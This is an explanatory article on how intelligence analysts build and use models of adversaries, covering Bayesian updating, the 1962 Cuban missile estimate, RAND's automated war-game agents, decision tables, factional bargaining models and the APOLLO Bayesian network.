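# Models of an adversary in strategic intelligence: how analysts use them and what happens when they are trusted too much

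## What an adversary model is and what analysts use it for

Strategic intelligence is the work of finding out what foreign states and armed groups can do, are doing and intend to do. *The NIS at a Glance*, a summary of the US National Intelligence Strategy, says its purposes are to warn of future developments and to support national security decisions. *What is Intelligence*, an official introduction to the American agencies, lists the President first among their customers. The services it describes include profiles of foreign leaders and judgments about how a proposed policy would turn out. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, also writes for the Cabinet, other policymakers and service members, according to the opening of its *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*.

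Many of these readers want a prediction. In *The Limits of Prediction* (2019), the CIA analyst Bobby W. cites a former head of analysis at the agency, who said that analysts are at their best writing scouting reports on the opposing team, while policymakers expect to hear the final score.

An adversary model is an explicit statement of an opponent's aims, beliefs, options and constraints, from which an analyst can derive the opponent's likely choices. It may take the form of a diagram, a table, a probability calculation or a computer program. Analysts who use no formal model still have one in their heads. In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) answers sceptics by arguing that anyone who imagines how a war would unfold is already running a model, but one with hidden assumptions and untested logic. Writing the model down lets a colleague change one assumption and see which conclusions change.

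### Capability and intent

An adversary's capability is what it is able to do, and its intent is what it has decided, or is disposed, to do. Late in 2025 the Pentagon reported that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies assessed that China did not currently plan to invade in 2027. Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reported both judgments, which are compatible because an army can prepare for a war that its government has no current plan to start. The agencies also judged that Beijing had no fixed timeline for unification and that Chinese officials saw a high risk of failure in an amphibious assault, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026).

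Analysts estimate capability better than they estimate intent. Robert Elder, a retired US Air Force general, acknowledges this in the preface to Air University's *From the Mind to the Feet* (2011), a collection of essays on reading an adversary's intentions. The book's introduction gives two common formulas for threat. One adds intent to capability, while the other multiplies intent, capability and opportunity, so the threat is zero if intent is zero, no matter how large the arsenal is.

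Capability is not easy to measure. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled that his colleagues had to raise their count of one Soviet bomber by some fifteen percent in a single year. But somebody in Moscow knew the true number. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) separates facts like this, which exist but which the analyst lacks, from matters that nobody knows because nobody has decided them yet. A well-placed spy or an intercepted message could reveal a hidden intention, but not one that has yet to form. A senior analyst once told W. that even a seat in a foreign cabinet meeting would not let him predict what that country would do, since so many players and interests shaped the outcome.

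An adversary's intent also shifts in response to the government trying to read it. During 1962 President Kennedy warned several times that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, uses the case to distinguish evidence that reflects an adversary's policy from evidence that may change it. Kennedy's warnings were the second kind, because they were meant to make missile shipments less likely. A careless analyst might have counted them as a sign that missiles were coming, reasoning that a president is more likely to issue such warnings when the danger is real.

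### Three uses of a model

Analysts use adversary models to explain what an opponent has done, forecast what it will do, and test how it would respond to a policy.

The most basic use of an adversary model is to explain past behaviour. In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union was sending large quantities of arms to Cuba. American analysts wrote in their estimate of 19 September that Moscow wanted to protect the Castro government against an American attempt to overthrow it. This is a modelled explanation, meaning that the reason given for the adversary's behaviour comes from a model rather than from evidence such as a captured order or a recorded conversation.

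Forecasting a choice is a different task. An analyst asked whether the Soviet Union would go on to install missiles that could strike American cities needs to give a probability, or at least rank the options.

Finally, analysts use the model to estimate how the adversary would respond to a policy. W. reports that analysts are uncomfortable when a policymaker asks how "they" would react to the options under consideration, because the question brings them close to advocacy. He thinks they should answer anyway, but conditionally, naming the factors that must stay constant for the judgment to hold.

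Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, works through a small example. A militant group has carried out one attack and must choose between seeking talks and attacking again. It values a negotiated deal at 100, a rebuff at 0 and a second attack at 40. If it thinks the government is equally likely to bargain or refuse, talks are worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 on average, so it seeks talks. The government then declares that it never negotiates with terrorists. The group lowers its estimate of the chance of a bargain to 0.3, which reduces the value of talks to 30 and makes a second attack the better choice. The group prefers talks only if it puts the chance of a bargain above 0.4. Its aims have not changed, so a model of those aims alone would miss the effect of the government's announcement.

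An analyst can check an explanation against the historical record and a forecast against what happens next. A policy test is much harder to check, because a government usually tries only one policy and never sees how the adversary would have responded to the others.

### Explaining well and forecasting badly

A model that explains everything an adversary has done so far can still fail to predict what it does next. The standard example is the September 1962 estimate. Its drafters reviewed how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier Cold War crises and had a good explanation for it, which was that Moscow understood the risk of an American military response. They concluded from the same reasoning that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. Aerial photographs taken on 14 October showed that it was doing so.

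Kent later speculated that Khrushchev had read American setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos as a softening of resolve, and so had judged the risk acceptable. This explanation fits the outcome, but *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith 2007), drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, notes that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared losing Cuba to an invasion. An explanation based on a model of the adversary can fit the whole record, including the surprise, and still be wrong about the reason. In Air University's volume, Gary Schaub of the Air War College repeats an old warning that an analyst with enough imagination can make any past action look like a rational pursuit of some goal.

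Statistical research on war has the same trouble, and there the failure has been measured. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, observed that large studies of conflict had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about when conflict would begin. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, later tested one of the most cited models of civil war, which James Fearon and David Laitin had fitted to data ending in 1999, by using it to forecast the following ten years. When they counted only probabilities above 0.5 as warnings, the model predicted 2 of 33 outbreaks and raised no false alarms. When they lowered the threshold to 0.05, it predicted 21 but raised 508 false alarms. Fearon and Laitin had not set out to forecast, and a model of countries at risk is quite different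 from a model of one leader's choice. Still, the variables that mattered in the old data were a poor guide to where and when the next war would start.

In intelligence work, a bad forecast is a reason to doubt the explanation behind it. Epstein thinks a bad forecast need not discredit an explanation, since plate tectonics explains earthquakes without allowing anyone to predict the date of the next one. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) disagrees, arguing that this view goes against centuries of scientific practice. Epstein's example does not carry over well to intelligence work, because geologists can measure the movement of the plates independently of any earthquake. An analyst who explains a leader's caution seldom has comparable access to the leader's reasoning, so forecasts are among the few visible tests of the explanation.

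### Bayes' rule in odds form

A forecast has to change as evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century clergyman, fixes by how much. It begins with two rival hypotheses, for example that a neighbouring state will attack this month and that it will not. An indicator is an observable event that is more likely if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely. The rule itself is one multiplication:

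revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance that the neighbour will attack, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The analyst then receives a report that the neighbour has moved field hospitals to the border, and judges this four times as likely before an attack as otherwise. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 19. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, 4 ÷ 23, or about 17%.

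Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 1,000 months like this one, with an attack in 50. If field hospitals move in 80% of the attack months and 20% of the quiet ones, they move in 40 attack months and 190 quiet ones. An attack therefore comes in 40 of the 230 months when hospitals move, or about 17%. The usual mistake is to hear "four times as likely" and conclude that the chance of attack is 80%, which would be correct only if an attack had been as likely as not beforehand.

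A second indicator with a ratio of 4 would raise the odds to 16 to 19, or about 46%, provided it carries information that the first did not. Two reports of the same hospitals count as one indicator. The ratio for an event also depends on the circumstances. Zlotnick describes a large power that threatens a small neighbour and then masses troops on the border. If the only peaceful alternative still credible is extreme pressure short of invasion, the troops are almost as likely under that alternative as under an invasion plan, so the ratio drops to about 1 and the odds barely change. An analyst setting a ratio must therefore already have a view of how this adversary behaves when it means to attack and when it means only to frighten, and that view is an adversary model even if it is unwritten.

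The CIA tried the method in 1967 on evidence from the Cuban crisis. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* reports that this retrospective test started with odds of 10 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles in Cuba as of January 1962. The evidence reduced the odds to 3 to 1 against by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October. The mid-September result was consistent with that month's estimate that missiles were unlikely, but the probability of missiles was rising fast. The people who ran the test knew the outcome, which may have influenced the ratios they assigned. There were also few separate items of evidence, so the result depended heavily on the starting odds.

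### Mirror-imaging, over-reliance and under-reliance

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that an adversary reasons and values things as the analyst does. The mistaken aims and beliefs then affect every later calculation in the model. Kent called seeing the world through the other man's eyes the first rule of estimating, and he was irritated by critics who offered the advice as news. Yet Smith finds that the Soviet decision-maker in Kent's estimate was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor", one who understood American public opinion. Nobody seems to have tested the assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. Writing down the model would not have corrected this assumption, but it would have made it explicit, so that someone could object.

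Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when the available evidence or the analyst's own knowledge should have led them to reject it. Under-reliance means rejecting output that was right and that the analyst had good reason to accept. Accepting a wrong output is not always over-reliance. If nothing known at the time counted against it, the analyst was unlucky. Kent defended his 1962 drafters on roughly these grounds.

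Trusting a model too little can also leave a government without warning, though over-reliance gets more attention, perhaps because its failures are more dramatic. Zlotnick describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which people read a series of events and judged how much likelier each event was under several war hypotheses than under peace. When their own ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 for a war hypothesis (95%), they typically settled on 2 to 1 (67%). Some of this caution may have been sensible, since multiplying the ratios of overlapping events overstates the case. But people who discount their own combined judgments this heavily will be inclined to dismiss a model that combines them correctly.

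Reducing one of the two errors also tends to increase the other. A general instruction to distrust the model will keep analysts from repeating some of its mistakes, but it will also lead them to dismiss some of its correct warnings. In the border example, an analyst who says war is coming overstates a 17% chance, while one who files the report away because peace remains more likely ignores a risk that has more than tripled.

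### From computer agents to persona models

Intelligence services acted out the enemy's thinking long before they had computers. Kent traced the practice back at least to the First World War and recalled one team, with former Communists among its members, that played the Kremlin's staff and produced flawless Marxist solutions that would not have interested any actual Soviet leader. In the 1980s the RAND Strategy Assessment System gave the roles to computer agents, which chose moves for Moscow and Washington by following written rules. APOLLO, a tool of the 2000s, modelled a single leader's decision and used probabilities instead of fixed rules. By the mid-2020s the CIA had a chatbot that let its analysts question simulated foreign leaders. Such a system is a persona model, a language model instructed to answer as a particular foreign leader or organisation. Analysts who doubted a RAND agent's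 move could look up the rule that produced it, but they cannot check a persona model's answer this way, because it has no such list of rules and any reason it gives is also generated text.

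## Choosing the form of the model

The form of a model limits the reasons an analyst can draw from it. In a 2002 paper, Paul Davis, who directed war-gaming research at the nonprofit RAND Corporation in the 1980s, sorted adversary models into four types. RAND reprinted the paper in Kulick and Davis's *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases* (2003). One question shows how the types differ: will a government withdraw its troops from a neighbour's territory if another country bombs it?

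### Davis's four types

An analyst can model an adversary by extrapolating from past cases. The analyst compares the current situation and the military option under consideration with earlier campaigns, such as the bombing of Germany in the Second World War or of Iraq in 1991, and predicts that the government will behave as others did in similar circumstances. The only explanation for the prediction is that similarity. Davis valued such models because the historical record often contradicts the theorists.

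The record can mislead too, because it consists of choices that adversaries made based on the consequences they expected. Bueno de Mesquita gives the example of alliances. Aggressors avoid countries whose allies look likely to fight, so the most reliable alliances rarely appear in counts of how often allies come to the aid of a country under attack. Some researchers overlook this and conclude that alliances are unreliable, because many of the allies they count did not help.

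A model based on political science starts from a theory of how states behave. It takes the same inputs, and its factors might include the type of government and the cohesion of the society. It again predicts behaviour, with an explanation that would apply to any government in the same position. It leaves out the leader's personality and culture, so two very different dictators in the same position would get the same forecast.

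The decision-theory model is typically a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows with probabilities attached. The analyst enters many situational factors, the adversary's options and the military option, and gets a probability, such as a 70% chance of withdrawal. Davis thought explanation was its weak point. An analyst can say which influences mattered, but when the diagram has dozens of variables, an outsider will struggle to see which factors the builder omitted or what assumptions are hidden in the numbers.

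Davis preferred what he called a synthetic cognitive model, which imitates the summary a leader might give to advisers at the moment of decision. The leader might say that there are three options, that the first two fail for different reasons, and that the third stands a chance. The inputs are a few structured factors, a description of the leader's character, and the options on both sides. The output is a probability for each version of the leader the analyst has described, with the reasons. Someone who asks why the second option looked too risky gets another short answer with a few more variables. Davis did not believe that leaders think in such an orderly way. He wanted to capture the conclusions they reach, and left out the process.

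Of the four, a cognitive model gives the explanations that are easiest to follow, which makes them the easiest to mistake for evidence. The reasons in those explanations come from the person who built the model. Davis was comparing his own method with its competitors, but he did not test the four against one another, and he wrote that he did not know whether his gave better results. He recommended using a mix.

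### What RAND learned from a million lines of code

Davis had already spent years on a much more ambitious kind of model. Around 1979 the US Department of Defense began looking for a way to combine war gaming with analytic modelling. War games were slow and expensive, and a single game could not show what would have happened with a different person playing the Soviet leader. RAND set out to automate all the players, as Davis (1984) explained in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* while the work was under way. A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union and a Blue Agent for the United States. A Scenario Agent decided what other countries would do, and a Force Agent worked out the results of battles. Analysts could replace any agent with a human team.

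The first Red Agent, which RAND demonstrated in January 1981, described every situation by its position on fifteen scales, including the location and level of the conflict. Its builders had specified what Moscow would do in a fairly small number of situations. In a new situation, the program found the closest one on its list and took the action attached to it. This produced plausible moves quickly, but Davis called the agent "essentially a black box". An analyst who asked why Moscow had escalated could learn only that the situation resembled another one on the list. The early Scenario Agent was easier to inspect because it ran on rules in an English-like language, and users could call up the rules behind a decision and change them.

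RAND later wrote its political agents in its own structured language, partly so that the agents could explain their decisions. Builders of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgment, usually got their rules by interviewing a specialist until there were no more to extract. But *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation* (Davis, 1988) pointed out that strategic policy has no acknowledged experts and no experimental data. Nobody had ever managed a war between nuclear superpowers. RAND's builders could consult people who knew the Soviet Union well, but they had to supply much of the theory of Soviet decisions themselves.

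The finished RAND Strategy Assessment System contained about a million lines of code. Its agents were automated leaders that decided when to go to war, when to escalate and when to stop. Davis considered the system an intellectual and technical success by 1988, but only a few people at RAND and almost nobody outside it ever used the whole system. Outside users such as the war colleges took only the simulation of combat and troop movements, and generally preferred human teams to the agents. Support for the project fell away when the Cold War ended. The combat models survived under another name, without the agents.

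The system lost support because the Cold War ended, but users had preferred human teams even before then. In a 2002 paper, Davis blamed the system's complexity. He thought that agents on this scale cost far too much to computerise and maintain for the insight they produced, and that the complexity got in the way of the clear thinking policymakers wanted. RAND had made the system modular in case this happened, so parts of it remained useful.

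### Limited rationality

Starting in 1990, Davis and his colleague John Arquilla built models small enough to present on a few slides. The first two were of Saddam Hussein. *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict* (Davis and Arquilla, 1991) turned the approach into a general method for defence planners. The method is based on an assumption that Davis calls limited rationality.

Decision theory sets a demanding standard for a rational choice. The decision-maker gives every outcome a numerical value, multiplies each value by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Under limited rationality, a leader only has to do the following:

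- consider a fairly good set of options;
- compare them side by side with the objectives in mind;
- think about the best and worst outcomes of each option as well as the likely one.

Such a leader may still hold false beliefs, dismiss unlikely dangers or give in to groupthink. The assumption rules out only people who act at random or directly against their own purposes. Davis thought that even Hitler and Stalin fit it.

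A decision table under limited rationality has a row for each option and columns for the likely outcome, the best outcome, the worst outcome and an overall assessment, all in ordinary words such as "good" or "very bad". The leader's character determines how much each column counts. A gambler looks mainly at the likely and best outcomes, while a cautious leader worries about the worst. Circumstances also matter. Davis borrowed from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, the idea that people in a very bad position accept gambles they would refuse if they were comfortable. An analyst who knows only that a leader was cautious in good times may therefore be badly surprised in a crisis.

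Even with the same options and the same values, leaders who choose in different ways will make different choices. A software model that a contractor built for a US intelligence research programme included several ways of choosing. National Security Innovation's *The Goal-Means (GM) Meta Model* (2009) describes a table of options and aims to which an analyst could apply standard expected utility or one of several shortcuts that people use under stress. The following scores, out of ten, are invented to show how much the rule can matter:

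| Option | Prestige | Security | Economy | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invade | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Blockade | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 | 4 |
| Negotiate | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 5 |

A leader who gives the three aims equal weight and adds up the scores chooses the blockade. A leader who puts prestige first, and uses the other aims only to break a tie, invades. A third, who picks the option with the least bad lowest score, negotiates. An analyst who got every score right but the choice rule wrong would still make the wrong forecast. The contractor had programmed all of these rules, but the version in the final demonstration in January 2009 used only a simple expected-utility calculation and a way of combining individuals' choices into a group's. RAND's users had also run only a small part of what its modellers built.

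A simple table can also compare action with inaction. According to Wright (2025), US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has tools that set out what an adversary thinks it would gain and lose by acting and by holding back. Holding back is easy to overlook, but an adversary that expects little from an attack may still launch one if it believes that waiting would be worse. A threat that only adds to the losses it expects from attacking may then not be enough to deter it.

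Davis was still arguing for small models decades later. In *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary*, Davis (2016) says that a good small model must account for history, culture, personality and imperfect information to avoid mirror-imaging. Small models have limited room for all this, and can reduce a leader's culture to one adjective in a table.

### Adding and multiplying

Choosing a simple model still leaves the question of how to combine its factors. Davis's 2003 paper, which appears in the same RAND volume, works through an example about escalation, meaning the use of weapons such as chemical or biological ones by a leader who is losing a war. It names four influences on the decision: the leader's values, the physical capability to escalate, the expected benefit of escalating, and the leader's mental state. The obvious first attempt is to score each factor from 1 to 5, with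 5 the most favourable to escalation, and take a weighted sum:

chance of escalation = (w₁ × values) + (w₂ × capability) + (w₃ × benefit) + (w₄ × mental state)

Davis leaves the weights open. If each is 0.05, four scores of 5 give a probability of 1. A leader who scores 5 on values, benefit and mental state but has no usable weapons, and so scores 1 on capability, gets 0.05 × (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) = 0.80. The formula puts the chance of escalation at 80% even though the leader has no means to escalate, because adding the scores lets strong motives make up for a missing capability.

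Davis's decision table, which lists combinations of factors with a probability for each, does not make this mistake. Three of its rows show how it works:

| Values favour escalation | Escalation improves prospects | Capability to escalate | Mental state favours escalation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.75 |
| No | No | Yes | No | 0.10 |
| Any | Any | No | Any | 0 |

An analyst can fill in such a table by asking an expert a few questions about specific situations, which are easier to judge than the weight "values" should have in general. Davis's imaginary expert gives escalation a probability of 0.75 when every factor points towards it, to avoid implying certainty. The expert considers capability indispensable, so every case without it gets 0. If the leader has the capability but every other factor points the other way, the probability is 0.10, since chance events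 could still bring about escalation. The expert then fills in the mixed cases with probabilities between 0.10 and 0.75.

The table also shows how to repair the formula. Capability has to multiply the other factors:

chance of escalation = capability × 0.05 × (values + benefit + mental state)

Here the analyst scores capability as 1 if the leader has it and 0 if not. If the leader has it, three scores of 5 give 0.75, the same as in the table, and three scores of 1 give 0.15, slightly more than the table's 0.10. Without the capability, the result is 0. The scale must include 0 because multiplying by a score that never fell below 1 could not rule escalation out. The additive and multiplicative formulas for threat differ in the same way.

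A weighted sum works when more of one factor can compensate for less of another, but it fails when one factor is a precondition for the rest. Davis and Arquilla used a weighted sum to model Saddam Hussein's view of the risks of invading Kuwait, though Davis warned that other cases might need a different rule.

Tables quickly become too large to fill in well. Four yes-or-no factors produce 16 combinations, but ten produce 1,024, and no expert will think carefully about each of those. Davis solves this by keeping three or four factors at the top and giving each a smaller table of its own. Capability, for instance, might depend on the state of the weapons and on whether orders can still reach the troops. The numbers in these tables are still guesses. Readers can see and criticize the logic, but they can't determine from the table whether 0.75 should have been 0.5.

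### Bargaining among several actors

All these models treat the adversary as a single decision-maker, though many decisions come out of a contest between factions. Davis acknowledged this when he listed leaders, officers, soldiers and civilians as separate adversaries with their own behaviour. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, built the best-known model of such contests and has applied it for the CIA and others. His *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) describes the original model, from the 1980s, and a more elaborate successor.

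The original model takes three numbers for each actor. The first is its position, the outcome it openly argues for, on a scale of possible outcomes. The second is its power to persuade others if everyone tried as hard as they could. The third is salience, or how much priority it gives the issue. Suppose a government must decide how much of its missile programme to give up in negotiations, from 0 (none) to 100 (all). The army wants to keep everything. The ruling party would trade the programme for an end to sanctions but is busy with other matters. The leader is in between.

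| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Power × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 0 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Leader | 60 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Ruling party | 100 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |

The model first calculates which position would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, with each actor's vote weighted by power times salience. The leader's position, 60, wins here and is the initial forecast.

Next, every actor considers whether to challenge each of the others. The following calculation leaves out attitudes to risk and assumes that a rival stays put if nobody challenges it. In a contest between the army and the leader, the party sides with the leader, whose position is closer to its own. Each of the three is 60 points closer to one contestant than to the other, so their votes are in proportion to the last column. The army has 40 of the 160 votes, so it has a 25% chance of winning if the leader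 resists. The probability that the leader resists equals its salience, 0.8, so the army's challenge would fail with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The army would gain 60 points if it succeeded and lose 60 if it failed, an average loss of 12 (0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 60 = −12), so it does not challenge the leader.

The leader makes the same calculation about the army. The leader's challenge fails with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the leader gains 36 points on average. Both sides see that the leader has the upper hand, so the model predicts a compromise. The weaker side moves by the distance between them, multiplied by its expected loss and divided by the stronger side's expected gain. The army therefore moves 60 × 12 ÷ 36 = 20 points, to a position of 20.

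The party would also lose by challenging the leader, by 8 points on average, while the leader would gain 32 by challenging the party. The party therefore gives up 10 points (40 × 8 ÷ 32) and moves to 90. The army and the party each expect to gain from challenging the other, so the model predicts a conflict between them. The party expects the smaller gain and would have to give way completely. But an actor that faces several equally enforceable demands accepts the one that moves it least, so the party settles with the leader instead.

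After one round the positions are 20, 60 and 90. The model repeats the procedure from there. The army and the party keep moving towards the leader, and the forecast stays at 60.

An analyst can then change a number and see how the result changes. If another crisis distracts the leader and the issue's salience to the leader falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the probability that the army's challenge fails drops to about 0.35. In the model, the army then challenges the leader, though it is no stronger than before. The model is good for explaining who would challenge whom and what would change their minds.

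The compromise formula also gives an odd result in this example. The army and the party would each fail 60% of the time against the leader, but the army gives up a third of the distance and the party only a quarter. Because the party is less attentive, the leader expects to beat it more easily, and the formula divides by the leader's expected gain. The weaker side therefore concedes less when the stronger side is more confident, which is hard to defend as a description of bargaining.

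The full model also estimates each actor's attitude to risk from how exposed its position leaves it to challenges, and then recalculates all the expected gains. Bueno de Mesquita's former firm owns the computer code, so outsiders have had to reconstruct the procedure from publications. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno De Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, found errors and inconsistencies in those publications but reproduced most of one published example, a European negotiation about when to introduce emission standards for cars. They could not reproduce another example published three years later.

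Scholz and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the probability that an unchallenged rival stays put. Bueno de Mesquita's publications set it at 1 in one place and 0.5 in others, and changing it from 1 to 0.5 reversed some countries' expectations of gain or loss. The forecast also didn't settle. The predicted delay for the standards was 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 from the second to the fifth, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. Unless the model has a good rule for when to stop, its answer depends on how many rounds the analyst runs. Scholz and colleagues may have misread a step, but the difficulty of checking whether they did is also a reason for caution.

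Bueno de Mesquita's successor model adds a rule that stops it when the actors' combined payoffs would fall in the next round. It also has a fourth input, resolve, which runs from 0 for an actor that will accept no compromise to 100 for one that will accept any agreement. Actors can make proposals, offer compromises, threaten, resist or back down. Each starts by assuming a 50% chance that a rival is a hawk, who would rather coerce than compromise, and updates that estimate by Bayes' rule as the rival acts. With three actors, the program works through six two-player games in every round. The changes make the actors' behaviour more realistic but make a forecast harder to explain on one page. Bueno de Mesquita intends both versions for negotiations in which coercion is possible, and expects them to do less well where the same parties meet repeatedly and trade favours.

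### Reading beliefs from speeches

A cognitive model needs a description of what the leader believes. Analysts can rarely ask the leader directly, but they can use operational code analysis to infer those beliefs from speeches and other public statements. Nathan Leites of RAND introduced the idea in *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951), where he derived the Soviet leadership's rules of conduct from Bolshevik writings. In 1969 the political scientist Alexander George reorganised it around ten questions. Five concern the leader's view of the world, such as whether politics is basically a matter of harmony or conflict and how far a person can control events. The other five concern methods, including how to choose goals, handle risk and time an action.

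Leites and George answered such questions by close reading, so two scholars could reach different conclusions from the same speeches. In 1998 Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young published a method based on counting verbs, and software can now apply it. The coder notes whether the speaker's own side or somebody else performs each action, and whether the action is cooperative (supporting, promising, rewarding) or hostile (opposing, threatening, punishing).

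Suppose a set of speeches contains 100 such verbs. The leader attributes 60 to others, 15 cooperative and 45 hostile. Subtracting the hostile share from the cooperative share gives 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50, on a scale from −1 to +1. This leader sees the political world as hostile. Of the 40 verbs about the leader's own side, 24 are cooperative and 16 hostile, which gives 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20, a mild preference for cooperation. Analysts treat the own side's share of all the actions, here 40%, as a measure of how much control the leader claims over events.

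Counting the words leaders use lets analysts compare leaders or see whether one leader's language has changed since last year. But speechwriters draft many of the texts, translators can change the force of a verb, and leaders choose words for their effect. A leader who wants to frighten a neighbour will sound hostile whether or not an attack is coming. Analysts can compare public speeches with private remarks, but they usually have few private remarks from a current adversary.

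A score of −0.50 gives an analyst grounds for describing the leader in a decision table as suspicious or quick to see threats, but it does not forecast what the leader will do, so someone still has to judge that. Operational code analysis is therefore best used to supply inputs to another model.

### Matching the form to the job

| Form | Question it suits | Data it needs | Time to build | Audience |
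|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | How often do governments in this situation give way? | Many comparable cases | Short if a dataset exists | Analysts, planners |
| Political-science structure | What pressures would any government face here? | Facts about the state and its rivals | Short for a rough version | Analysts, planners |
| Probability network | How should the odds change with new reports? | Probabilities for every link | Long, but quick to revise | Specialist analysts |
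| Cognitive decision table | Which option would this leader choose, and why? | Knowledge of the leader and the moment | Days to weeks | Senior policymakers |
| Bargaining model | Which faction will get its way? | Position, power and salience of each actor | Depends on the number of actors | Analysts, negotiators |
| Operational code | What does this leader believe about conflict? | A large set of speeches | Short with software | Profilers, model builders |

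Analysts should choose the form of a model to suit the question. Bueno de Mesquita writes that statistical models are most valuable when the past is a good guide to the future, while games are also useful when a break with the past is possible. An analyst cannot learn from a record of earlier bombing campaigns that a leader has just lost the support of the army. But a detailed portrait of one leader can make an unusual outcome seem natural, and comparing that outcome with past cases can help correct the impression.

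Analysts may lack the data for the most suitable model. A bargaining model is of little use if nobody can name the factions, and a new leader may have given too few speeches for quantitative analysis. Time also limits the choice. Davis reported that the most useful work on Saddam Hussein took days and weeks, and writing it up properly took months more. Other researchers revised probability networks within minutes or hours during war games, but those networks already existed.

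The best form may ultimately depend on who will use the model. Senior officials cannot discuss dozens of variables at once, and Davis doubted that they would accept a complex model's output unless someone could explain it with a simpler one. For war games, Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, want AI agents to help players understand how an adversary with uncertain or mistaken information might see a conflict, which an agent that merely plays well would not do.

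Analysts can still use a detailed model for background study and a simple one in the meeting, provided that they don't drop a factor because the detailed model cannot calculate it. Before the ground offensive against Iraq in 1991, most American analyses predicted a hard battle with thousands of friendly casualties. According to Davis, only the analysts who insisted on including the Iraqi army's fighting quality, which they had to estimate by judgment, got it right.

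## Building a probability model of a leader's decision

In 2001 a small team of psychologists and decision analysts began working with American intelligence analysts on APOLLO, a program that forecasts one leader's choice with a Bayesian network. Davis thought such diagrams explained too little. *APOLLO* (Sticha, Buede and Rees, 2005) describes the procedure in enough detail for a reader to redo part of the arithmetic. HumRRO, the research organisation where Sticha worked, still offers clients models of this kind.

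The team's main example is an unnamed leader whose opponents have organised a national strike. They built the model after the strike, when they already knew how it had ended, so the example illustrates how the method works but is not evidence that it can predict a decision.

### The two-day meeting

Analysts, model builders and outside experts on the country meet for two days. A facilitator leads the discussion while a colleague builds the network on a computer and projects it onto a screen. A notetaker records each decision and the reasons for it. Much of this format is meant to stop people from deferring to one another. Sticha and colleagues worried about the weight that groups give to the senior expert, the agency's published line and "the analyst with the biggest fistful of cables". They thought a shared diagram would keep the argument on the subject, and that having outsiders present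 would make it safer for staff analysts to express unpopular views. Several participants praised the meetings without being asked, but their praise doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate.

The group usually needs about four hours to define the question. "Will he attack?" is often too crude, because a leader also chooses how much force to use, when, and against whom. For the strike, the analysts settled on six options:

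- leave the country;
- make concessions;
- hold a referendum;
- let a regional organisation arbitrate;
- wait out the strikers;
- repress them, with violence if necessary.

In principle, the options should be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. These are not strictly exclusive, since a leader could offer concessions in the first week and send in troops in the third. Sticha and colleagues accepted some overlap. Omitting an option is a more serious problem. Because the listed probabilities add up to 100%, the missing option has a probability of zero, and no later report can raise it, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

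The group then considers what the leader wants and how each aim would affect the choice. The strike model put the probability that the leader's main objective was revolution at 69%, and that it was clinging to power at 23%. The rest was split among three other aims. The resulting forecast was a 39.3% probability of waiting out the strike and a 24.1% probability of violent repression.

### Filling in the tables

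Next the group adds events that could affect the decision, one at a time. The strike model included the army's support for the leader, shortages, violence in the streets, a march on the palace and the treatment of the strike's organisers. By this point the group has usually been working for a day and a half.

Each variable needs a conditional probability table, which says how probable each of its states is, given the states of the variables that point to it. An arrow runs from the leader's decision to the treatment of the organisers, so that table has one row for each option:

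| If the leader decides to | Organisers left alone | Lawful jail or fines | Unlawful detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the country | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Make concessions | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Hold a referendum | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Accept arbitration | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Wait out the strike | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Repress the strikers | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

To fill in the last row, an expert imagines that the leader has chosen repression and judges what would happen to the organisers. The network uses such judgments to calculate what the analyst wants to know, which is how likely it is that the leader has chosen repression, given what has happened to the organisers. Analysis of competing hypotheses, a better-known technique, would record the same judgments as plus and minus signs, which cannot give a probability.

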